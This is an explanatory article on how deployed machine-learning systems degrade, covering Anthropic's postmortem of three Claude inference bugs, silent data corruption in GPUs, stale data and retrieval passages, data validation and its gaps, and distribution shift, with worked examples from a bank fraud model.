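In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimisations, so the same model can behave differently depending on which type of chip it runs on.

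The routing bug began on 5 August, when some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests with up to a million tokens of context. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

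Because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, some users had long runs of bad answers while others saw none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, causing a performance optimisation to occasionally give a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

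The history of the compiler bug goes back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude models calculate token probabilities in bf16, but one of the TPU's processors works natively in 32 bits, so the compiler may convert some steps to 32 bits to save time. Steps running at different precision gave different results for which token was most probable, as in the example of 10.01 and 10.02. Engineers added a workaround for the temperature-zero case.

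In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, since the rewrite seemed to solve the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding another bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the tokens with the highest probabilities. Small mistakes among the least probable tokens are acceptable in this operation, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

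Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests. It was very hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. They then switched to an exact version of top-k, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had.

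Anthropic's benchmarks and spot checks had missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing bug may also have lowered the overall success rate too little for a test to detect. Suppose a misrouted request succeeds 60% of the time instead of 80%. (These two rates are invented, since the postmortem does not say how much worse the answers were.) If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, while a test of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server bypasses the routing bug. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

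Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine load-balancing change.

### Why chips miscalculate and memory checks miss it

In all three cases the chips executed their instructions correctly. A faulty chip can return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption.

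Some faults are transient, as when a particle from a cosmic ray disturbs a single calculation on a healthy chip. Others are permanent defects that factory tests missed or that develop as the chip ages. A permanent defect may cause errors only at a certain temperature or voltage, or with certain numbers, in which case engineers call it intermittent. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for older kinds of random bit flip, but does not say over what period. It attributes the higher rate to the growing density of circuits on AI chips.

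*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 faulty GPUs from the clusters ByteDance uses to train language models. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that intensive computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance until they make arithmetic errors.

Data-centre memory uses error-correcting codes, which store a few check bits alongside the data to show whether any bits have changed when a program reads it back. The usual codes can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but they can't detect that a value was wrong before it was stored. If a chip multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the memory computes check bits for 13, and a later check finds no error.

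At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that the faulty GPUs had normal temperatures and clock speeds, and that their memory error counts were unrelated to their miscalculations. Memory protection can also miss errors in memory itself. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a stored number in which a single bit flipped without triggering the error-correcting code.

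### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

A bf16 number has 16 bits, and the damage from flipping one depends on its position. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which hardly matters. Flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 1. Flipping the top exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10^38, the largest power of two the format can represent.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the general rule. If the exponent bits have positions *j* from 0 to 7, then, as long as the result stays within the normal range:

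- changing bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*)
- changing bit *j* from 1 to 0 divides it by the same amount

For the top bit, this factor is 2^128. Numbers below 2 have a zero there, so a flip makes them enormous, while numbers of 2 or more have a one, so a flip shrinks them nearly to zero. Corruption is therefore much more dangerous in small numbers than in large ones.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped one bit position at a time in the inputs of matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's arithmetic. Only flips in the exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flipping the highest exponent bits produced NaN ("not a number"), a marker for an undefined result that spreads to nearly every later calculation that uses it.

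Real defects often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU for three million simulator-hours and describes several bits flipping at once, in patterns that follow how the chip groups its work. Lei and colleagues saw something similar in a real GPU, where wrong results came mostly in runs of four neighbouring values at regular intervals. They traced these errors to one matrix unit on the chip. Experiments that flip bits at random therefore only roughly approximate such faults.

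### What real faulty machines do to a model in training

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from training, which works in many small steps. In each step, the model processes some text (the forward pass) and software measures its prediction error (the loss). The backward pass then calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and the software adjusts the weights. An error in one step can affect all later steps and may persist in the deployed model.

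Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. They fixed the order of every operation so that two healthy machines would give identical results and any difference came from the faulty hardware. To see how much damage arose at each stage, they repeatedly overwrote the faulty machine's values with correct ones, either after each block of calculations or after each training step. Finally, they let the errors accumulate.

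With corrections after each block, three of the 15 machines showed no errors. On the worst one, 2.9% of the values in one kind of calculation were wrong. The effect on the gradients was small, with an error of at most 5.1% of the gradient's size in any step on any machine.

When errors could accumulate, the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's, but the loss curves looked the same. The drift was not necessarily harmful, since training can produce many different sets of weights that work about equally well. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than when the researchers only changed the order of the training data.

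One model, however, ended with zero accuracy on a task where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%, after its loss spiked near the end of training. Models on two other machines had similar spikes in the middle of the same task but recovered because they had time to train further. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty hardware, found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is, so the same chip may be harmless in one training run and ruin another.

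Fifteen machines are too few to estimate how often this happens. Lei and colleagues provide better evidence from AEGIS, a detection system that ran during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Google's estimate for its Gemini training was similar, at one every week or two. Thirteen of the 18 incidents came in the first half of the period, and the rate fell as engineers removed faulty GPUs.

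All the incidents came from lasting defects, but none of the defects caused an error every time. One GPU passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later. Zheng and colleagues replayed the calculations that had exposed each faulty GPU and found error rates between 100% and one in 100 million. In another case they describe, engineers started training ten times from the same saved state, and the loss spiked in only some runs, at different steps. Engineers who see such symptoms usually suspect their software first and can spend weeks looking for a bug that does not exist.

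### Injected faults: what fades and what lasts

Researchers cannot choose where a real chip fails, so several groups have created faults deliberately. Xia and colleagues studied transient faults by training two small language models and, in 1% of the steps, corrupting 100,000 values in one chosen part of the calculation. They flipped four random bits in each value, then compared the largest rise in the loss with the rise that remained at the end.

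Among errors in the forward pass, those in the queries and keys of attention did the most lasting damage. Attention is how a model draws on earlier text. For each token, the model calculates a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another's key to determine how much of the other token's value to use. If a query is wrong, the model draws on the wrong words, but the resulting numbers are of ordinary size and the loss barely changes. Later weight updates then build on this misdirected attention.

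Errors in the values, or in the layers that process the result of attention, had the opposite pattern, causing large jumps in the loss that mostly faded over the following steps. In the backward pass, an error's location mattered much less, and most errors did similarly large damage.

Altenbernd and colleagues also found the backward pass far more sensitive, but in their experiments the forward pass was generally robust. The disagreement may be due to differences between the experiments. Xia and colleagues corrupted many values at once, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues simulated a defect in one small part of one GPU. At the most sensitive points, each injected fault set training back by an average of 30 to 40 steps. They injected faults far more often than real chips produce them, so this figure describes the harm per fault, not how much progress a company should expect to lose.

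Permanent faults have more chances to do damage. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then replayed these patterns on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of small GPT-2 models. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with normal perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text).

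Some of the other runs crashed or got steadily worse after a burst of NaNs. Others finished without any NaN but with a worse model. In some runs the loss stayed normal while the weights drifted, and the models later lost some accuracy on tests of reading comprehension and pronouns. Even models that had apparently recovered from a spike in the loss did worse on these tests. Faults in 1% of steps or fewer had no clear effect on perplexity, but faults in at least 5% of steps often had one.

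The number format changed the type of failure, as the results for the smaller model show.

| Format | Crashed | Finished with changed perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format FP8 as the most resilient, but this holds only for the runs that finished, and FP8 had the most crashes. A developer might still prefer it, because a crash is at least visible.

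Errors in the weight gradients did little harm in this study, partly because the software averages these gradients over all 16 GPUs, which dilutes one GPU's mistake. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, without this averaging. They warn that averaging can also do harm, because if one GPU contributes an infinite value, the average becomes infinite, and a standard safeguard then discards every GPU's work for that step.

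### Finding faulty chips and what it costs

The obvious defence is to test the chips, but standard tests miss most of these faults. Zheng and colleagues report that stress tests with artificial calculations overlook more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many errors appear only with particular operations and numbers. On eight faulty machines at ByteDance, the vendor's diagnostic program found two. (These machines had already passed tests before entering service, so the comparison is hard on the program.)

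The other option is to check the real work as it happens. For matrix multiplication, a checksum does this by computing the sum of each row of the result in two ways and comparing them. With low-precision numbers, the two sums rarely match exactly, because rounding causes small differences that can look like faults or hide them. Ma and colleagues could not make checksums reliable, but Lei and colleagues did so by summing the more precise 32-bit values that the chip holds before it rounds them to bf16. Checksums based on the rounded results did not locate any incidents in production.

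Training often calculates the same thing twice to save memory. AEGIS also compares these two results, and this comparison found 12 of its 18 incidents. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses the same redundancy to reduce the overhead of full duplicate execution.

| Defence | How it works | Added running time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Lei and colleagues) | Checksums and repeated calculations | 0.86% in production | Leaves some operations unchecked |
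| SDCHunter (Zheng and colleagues) | Replays suspicious steps on two halves of the cluster and compares them | Under 4% | Starts only after someone notices a problem |
| Update check (Altenbernd and colleagues) | Looks for sudden jumps in weight updates and repeats the step | About 1% | Misses small errors |
| TrainSDC (Xia and colleagues) | Calculates queries and keys twice, watches for abnormal sizes and rescales gradients | 1.65% to 6.76% | Assumes that faults are transient |

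TrainSDC applies the rule about exponent bits by rescaling gradients. It multiplies them by 2^15 during the backward pass and divides them by the same number afterwards. While the gradients are scaled up, more of their exponent bits are ones, so a bit flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to make it enormous.

These overheads were measured on different models and machines, so they are not directly comparable. When Xia and colleagues tested a version of the update check themselves, it added 11% to 12% to the running time instead of about 1%. Both groups also turned off fault injection while their systems repeated a step. A permanently defective chip could make another error during the repeat, and if it made the same one, the two results would agree.

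### Evidence from live inference

Findings about training are hard to apply to inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. An error in one answer does not change the weights, so it does not carry over to the next user. It can still affect the rest of that answer, because the model continues from what it has already written. Operators also have no loss curve to watch, because nobody supplies the correct answers.

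Meta, which runs a very large number of chips, writes that silent corruption in inference can affect thousands of users and alter recommendations and language models' answers, and that corrupted results can bypass privacy and integrity rules. Meta gives no count of incidents and no example of a wrong answer. Anthropic's postmortem documents wrong computation in live inference much better, but the cause there was software.

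The other evidence comes from injected faults. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) disturbed individual GPU instructions during inference and measured how often faults in different types of instruction led to silent or detected errors. Altenbernd and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sun and others, which found that random bit flips significantly degraded language models' output and that larger models were no more resilient. Such experiments show what a fault can do once it occurs, but not how often chips in live services produce one.

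ByteDance's training figures allow a very rough estimate of the rate in inference. At one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a company with a single eight-GPU server would have one about every 28 years, while a company with 100,000 GPUs would have one nearly every day. The true rate could be higher or lower, because chips do different calculations under different loads in inference. The number of incidents is also a poor guide to the number of bad answers, since a defective GPU can keep making errors until someone removes it.

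How long it takes to find a faulty chip depends on the checks. Meta's most thorough tests run on each machine only every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance, so a chip that goes bad just after a test could serve wrong answers for up to two months. A lighter set of tests runs alongside normal work and covers all the machines within days. Meta also looks for suspicious patterns in software crashes, and reports that this method outperforms its tests by 41%. When Zheng and colleagues tried the same method on GPUs used for training, it found only 17.5% of the defective ones, because the corruption had already happened by the time anything unusual appeared in the logs.

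## How input data lose quality after deployment

A system whose software and chips work correctly can still give wrong answers if the records it receives don't match the facts. Some records are wrong when a person or a sensor creates them. Others become wrong later because the facts change and nobody updates the record.

International standards divide data quality into several dimensions, and *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) includes five of them. Accuracy means a value matches the truth, completeness means no expected value is missing, and consistency means values don't contradict each other. Currentness means the data are the right age for their use, and timeliness means they become available soon enough after the event. The old home address in the bank example is complete and consistent but no longer current.

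### Why a model accepts a wrong value

Suppose the bank's fraud model has a single input *x*, the distance between the shop and the customer's home in hundreds of kilometres. It calculates a score of −2 + 0.5*x* and turns the score into a probability:

probability of fraud = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

For a payment 400 kilometres from home, *x* is 4, the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. If the terminal sends no location and the software sets *x* to a default of 0, the score is −2 and the probability is about 0.12. The software raises no error, because the formula gives a probability for any number.

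| What went wrong | Value of *x* | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.50 |
| Missing location replaced by 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Missing location replaced by −1 | −1 | 0.08 |
| Distance calculated in miles | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| Old home address, 1,200 km from the shop | 12 | 0.98 |

Programmers fill in missing values because many machine-learning algorithms can't process an empty one. For this reason, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, used placeholders outside the normal range, such as −1 for an age. A model trained on such placeholders can learn that they mark missing values, but the formula above isn't trained, so it treats −1 as a distance just below zero. A default of 0 is worse in one respect, because 0 is also a valid distance.

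Category codes can change meaning. If a payment network renumbers its shop types so that code 7 means jewellery instead of groceries, the model still receives a valid code and applies what it learned about groceries. Dates can be misread in a similar way. Jung and colleagues describe a system that stores only the last two digits of a birth year and infers the wrong century, so that 1926 becomes 2026.

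Duplicates often arise when a connection drops and software resends a record. A customer who made three payments in an hour may then appear to have made six, which is also a plausible number. The duplicate rows in Cloudflare's feature file caused a crash only because they exceeded a limit. Late records, by contrast, make a count too low, as with the bank's delayed payment counter.

Many programs also work from a copy or search index of a table, which they refresh on a schedule. *OpenTableRAG* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about a company's financial tables. About half the tables change every day, but the system refreshes its index of cell values only at midnight, when traffic is low. A change made at nine in the morning therefore takes fifteen hours to reach the index, and until then the search runs normally on the old values.

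### Dirty sensors and problems that build up unseen

A worn or dirty sensor still delivers an image or a reading in the usual format. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) collects examples from 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as health care, farming and road safety. Models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed on live images with small specks of dust. After wind and rain moved traffic cameras, the models that used their images stopped detecting violations. One participant warned that a model could mistake a blurred image, or one with a drop of oil on it, for cancer.

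The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem causes harm at a later stage. Of the participants, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Cascades that began with changes in the physical world, including sensor faults, affected 54.7% of participants. These took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and nearly always appeared after deployment.

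Developers had few direct measures of data quality, so they watched the accuracy of the whole system. Many had trained their models on data gathered under controlled conditions, and their field gave little credit for work on data. The percentages come from 2020 interviews with people the researchers found partly through personal contacts, so they don't show how common cascades are in general. Some cascades began with poor documentation or a lack of expertise rather than decay.

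### Outdated documents in a search index

Language models often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If a passage is out of date, the model receives fluent, relevant text that contains the wrong answer.

The search program usually can't recognise an outdated passage, because it ranks texts by similarity of meaning. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives two notes as an example, "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". Both match a question about the port almost equally well. Searching for near-identical notes to find outdated ones would also fail. Contradictory statements were on average more similar to the original than rephrasings were, since changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

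*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often similarity search ranks outdated statements first, using 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. This happened on 53% of the test questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current statement first for 92.5% of the questions, but the outdated one usually remained among the top five results, all of which go into the prompt.

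Older versions of a statement can greatly affect a language model's accuracy if they are not deleted. Murshed compared two methods, one that had deleted older versions and one that had kept them. For every question, both methods returned the same statement first. When the statements carried no dates, accuracy differed between the methods by 29.5 percentage points for one language model that read the results and by 65.6 points for the other.

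Deleting old versions works only if the software can tell that two statements concern the same fact. When every statement gave the person's or organisation's full name, a method that matched exact names put the current statement first 97.2% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. A method that also accepted partial matches reached 71.4%.

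Adding dates to passages helps language models but doesn't stop outdated passages from causing wrong answers. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test from changes between monthly versions of Wikipedia. They dated every passage and told the models to prefer the newest information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of the questions correctly and 4.3% wrongly, and gave no definite answer to the rest. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, it answered 81.1% correctly and 14.1% wrongly. Placing the newest passage first raised its share of correct answers to 88.4%, but lowered that of a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 54.5% to 41.4%.

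When the search returned only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers. They were more likely to express uncertainty when it returned nothing useful. These models date from 2024. Newer ones may reason better about dates, but they still can't use a current passage that the search didn't find. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a search engine that ranked older documents lower. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%.

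Another approach is to settle which documents are current before the search begins. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people approve each version of a document and the search covers only approved versions. In a test of 30 questions, 97% of the answers were acceptable, compared with 90% to 93% for ordinary keyword search. The difference is only one or two questions, and the product comes from the lead author's company. The approach also depends on someone withdrawing the old version when the facts change.

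### How automated data validation works

Companies use automated data validation to catch bad records before they reach a model. Amazon and Google published two influential descriptions of the practice. In *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) presented "unit tests" for data, modelled on the small tests that programmers write for code. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that input errors can cancel out any gains from better algorithms, and that companies should treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithms.

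Schelter and colleagues use the example of a video service that collects viewing records every day. Validation of such a batch typically has five steps:

1. A schema lists the expected columns and the type of value in each. The program checks that the customer number, title, start time and other columns are present and have the right type.
2. Completeness rules set the share of values that may be missing. The customer number, for instance, must never be empty.
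3. Range and consistency rules define which values make sense. A count can't be negative, viewing must start before it ends, and the priority must be either "hi" or "lo".
4. The program compares the batch with earlier ones. If the number of records is more than three standard deviations from the previous average, it issues a warning, and beyond four it reports an error.
5. The company decides what to do with a batch that fails. It can reject the batch, keep using the previous one or ask a person to look.

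Suppose the service usually receives a million records a day, with a standard deviation of 20,000. A batch of 950,000 would pass, one of 930,000 would trigger a warning, and one of 910,000 would count as an error. A fault that lost 5% of the records every day would therefore go unnoticed. If it continued, the average would fall until the smaller batches counted as normal.

Stricter limits would catch this fault but raise more false alarms. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that improved precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem, by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier method at a large technology company. An unusual batch may also be correct, because customers have changed their habits.

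### What validation misses

Schelter and colleagues distinguish syntactic accuracy, which means that a value is one of those allowed, from semantic accuracy, which means that it is true. If a shop's catalogue lists a red shirt as "blue", the entry still passes a check for allowed colours. Most validation rules check only syntactic accuracy, since checking semantic accuracy requires another source of information.

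Jung and colleagues measured this gap by damaging a table of hospital data. In one test they divided half the numbers in each affected column by 100, as if someone had changed the unit. In another they replaced half the text values with different values from the same column. Each check gives a score from 0 to 1, so if a check caught all the damaged values and nothing else, its score would fall by about 0.5.

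| Check | Change after wrong units | Change after swapped values |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number within the range seen before? | 0.00 | not applicable |
| Has this exact value occurred before? | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| Does the column have the usual mix of values? | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| Does the value agree with the other columns? | not applicable | −0.89 |
| Does a language model consider the value correct? | −0.47 | −0.57 |

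The range check missed every wrong unit because the smaller numbers were still within the normal range. The second check did well on units partly because this table contains few distinct numbers. It would reject many correct payment amounts because they were new.

Comparing columns is a good way to find swapped values, but it needs one column that determines another, as a postcode determines a city. In a second data set, about patients' falls, the program found no such exact relationship, so the check gave no result. The language model detected both kinds of damage, but it needed one request per cell, or about 33 million for one pass over the second data set, and the researchers left it out of that experiment.

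The completeness rule also fails to catch missing locations if the bank's software replaces them with zero before validation, because the column is then full. Old addresses pass whenever validation runs, because they were correct when entered and too few go out of date each week to make one batch look different from the last. A rule based on when a customer last confirmed an address could flag the ones most likely to be wrong, though it can't supply the new ones.

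### How much accuracy falls

The second data set contains 745,380 synthetic patient records. Jung and colleagues trained a model on clean records to predict which patients had fallen, then gave it damaged ones. They combined five faults: a failed data transfer that left medical fields empty, missing nursing assessments, wrong risk categories, ages shifted by 100 years and misspelled diagnosis codes. They measured the model's performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who fell above a random one who did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

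| Share of damaged cells in the affected columns | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.879 |
| 1% | 0.878 |
| 5% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 0.856 |
| 25% | 0.826 |
| 50% | 0.776 |

Accuracy declines gradually. At 1% damage, the drop is smaller than the normal variation between test runs, so nobody would notice it from accuracy alone, even though some patients' ages are wrong by a century. Unlike the bank's formula, the model could treat missing values as missing instead of reading them as zeros.

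These figures don't apply to other systems. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026), which examined 14 models on two data sets, notes that the same errors may hardly affect one model and badly harm another. A company that wants to know how much bad data its model can tolerate has to add errors to a copy of its data and measure how the model's performance changes.

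Damaged training data has a different effect because it changes the model itself. *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality* (2025) describes an image classifier that reached 88.52% accuracy when trained on clean pictures. When the researchers retrained it from scratch with some damaged pictures, accuracy stayed above 80% for most kinds of damage as long as fewer than a quarter of the pictures were damaged. Above that share, accuracy fell sharply.

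### How retraining makes a temporary fault permanent

Companies regularly retrain models on recent records, including any that a fault has damaged. Suppose a bank processes a million payments, 100,000 of them far from the customer's home. A fault in some terminals causes the software to record 30% of those distant payments as local.

| | Fraud among local payments | Fraud among distant payments |
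|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 450 of 900,000 (0.05%) | 1,000 of 100,000 (1%) |
| Damaged records | 750 of 930,000 (0.08%) | 700 of 70,000 (1%) |

In the correct records, fraud is 20 times as common among distant payments as among local ones. In the damaged records it is only about 12 times as common, so a model trained on them gives distance less weight. After engineers repair the terminals, new inputs are correct, but the model still gives distance too little weight. To fix it, the bank has to find the damaged records, correct or remove them, and train the model again.

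Google recommends saving the inputs that the live model received as a defence against training-serving skew. This does not prevent the problem here, because the saved inputs include the faulty values. The bank would also need to save the original data and record which values the software had filled in.

A model's own decisions can preserve a fault too. If the bank blocks an honest payment because of an old address and records it as fraud, the next model learns from a false label. If the bank leaves blocked payments out of the training data, the next model has no evidence that such payments are usually honest. In either case, the bank can't detect the mistake from its records. It could let a small random sample of suspicious payments through to find out which are honest, but it would have to accept some thefts.

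Recommendation systems learn from clicks, so a temporary data fault can have lasting effects. If a faulty data feed hides a song for a week, few people click on it. The retrained model then ranks it lower, so it still gets few clicks after the feed works again.

In 2022 Unity, which makes tools for building video games and sells advertising in them, disclosed a large loss involving bad data. Its Audience Pinpointer uses machine learning and live user data to decide how much to bid for each advertisement, according to *Story Stocks®*, a column on the financial site Briefing.com. Advertising revenue started the year well but slowed in February and March. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello named two causes: a fault in the company's platform had made Pinpointer less accurate, and part of the training data had lost its value, partly because Unity had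 taken in bad data from a large customer.

In May, Unity forecast that both faults would cost it about $110 million for the year, including the cost of delaying new products while its teams made repairs. Unity didn't say how much of that was due to the bad data or what was wrong with the data.

Removing the bad data was not enough for Unity to recover. The company had to rebuild the data, then train and improve the models, and then wait for customers to increase their spending again. It expected about 60% of the loss in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Riccitiello said the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency", and it also began to install monitoring, alerts and recovery systems for data problems.

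## Distribution shift: when accurate data no longer resemble the training data

Distribution shift can make the bank's fraud model perform worse even when every address is current and every terminal works, because customers and thieves change their habits. The bank then has to change the model or how it uses the model's output, and which change helps depends on what has shifted.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

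Let *x* be a model's input and *y* the correct answer. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of meeting that input together with that answer. There are two ways to split it:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

For the bank, P(*x*) is how often each kind of payment occurs, and P(*y* | *x*) is the share of payments of that kind that are fraudulent. P(*y*) is the share of all payments that are fraudulent, and P(*x* | *y*) is how often each kind of payment occurs among fraudulent payments or among honest ones.

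Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical models degrade, use these terms to define three types of shift:

- In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, a hospital takes a model trained on elderly patients and uses it for younger ones, in whom the same findings still indicate the same disease.
- In label shift, P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. An outbreak makes a disease more common, but sick patients look as they did before.
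- In concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes. New clinical guidelines, for instance, attach a different diagnosis to the same findings.

Real shifts often combine more than one type. In the lockdown example, the growth in online payments is covariate shift. There is also concept shift, because a customer's first online purchase used to be a warning sign of fraud and is now usually legitimate.

### When a disease becomes rarer

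Suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick people (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy people (its specificity). A clinic tests 1,000 people, 10% of whom are sick, and then another 1,000, 2% of whom are sick.

| | 10% sick | 2% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 16% |

The test works exactly as before, but a doctor who still treats an alarm as an even chance of disease will now be wrong most of the time. The probability of disease given an alarm has fallen, so label shift changes P(*y* | *x*) too. Unlike in concept shift, though, the clinic can calculate the change from a single number, the new frequency of the disease:

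new odds after an alarm = old odds after an alarm × (new odds before testing / old odds before testing)

The old odds of disease after an alarm were 1:1. The odds before testing fell from 1:9 to 1:49, so the clinic multiplies the old odds by 9/49, which gives about 0.18:1, or a probability of 16%. The clinic can correct the output this way without retraining, as long as the test still flags the same share of sick people and the same share of healthy people as before.

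Label shift is easy to overlook because it leaves the ranking of patients intact. ROC-AUC measures only this ranking, so it does not depend on how common positive cases are. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models ranked patients about equally well throughout, but their predicted probabilities drifted from the true rates because both the injury's frequency and its relationship to the inputs had changed.

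### Reweighting old data

Covariate shift has its own correction. If *p*(*x*) is the old frequency of an input and *q*(*x*) the new one, the expected loss on the new data is:

sum over *x* of *q*(*x*) × loss(*x*) = sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)] × loss(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over the old data in which each case has the weight *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*). Suppose 10% of the payments in the bank's training data were online and now half are. The model misclassifies 2% of shop payments and 8% of online ones, so its overall error rate rises from 2.6% to 5%. The bank can calculate the 5% from its old data by giving each online payment a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each shop payment a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A new model trained with the same weights fits online payments more closely. From the new data, the bank needs only the inputs, not the correct answers, which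 may arrive weeks later when customers report fraud.

Reweighting fails where training data are absent. If the bank introduces payments by phone, *p*(*x*) is zero for them, and no weight can replace the missing examples. Reweighting is also unreliable where training data are scarce. If only 10 of 10,000 old payments were online and each gets a weight of 500, together they carry half the total weight. A single fraud among them would put the estimated fraud rate for online payments at 10%.

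Reweighting also fails when P(*y* | *x*) has changed. Suppose thieves have moved online since the bank collected its data. The old data then understate online fraud, and giving the old online payments a weight of 5 makes the new model rely even more on outdated labels. The bank can't detect this change from the inputs alone.

### How fast models lose accuracy

Model performance declines over time at very different rates. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared types of neural network on three collections of time-stamped material. For each period, they trained a model on all data up to and including that period and tested it on every other period. They subtracted its average score on later periods from its score on unseen examples from the last training period.

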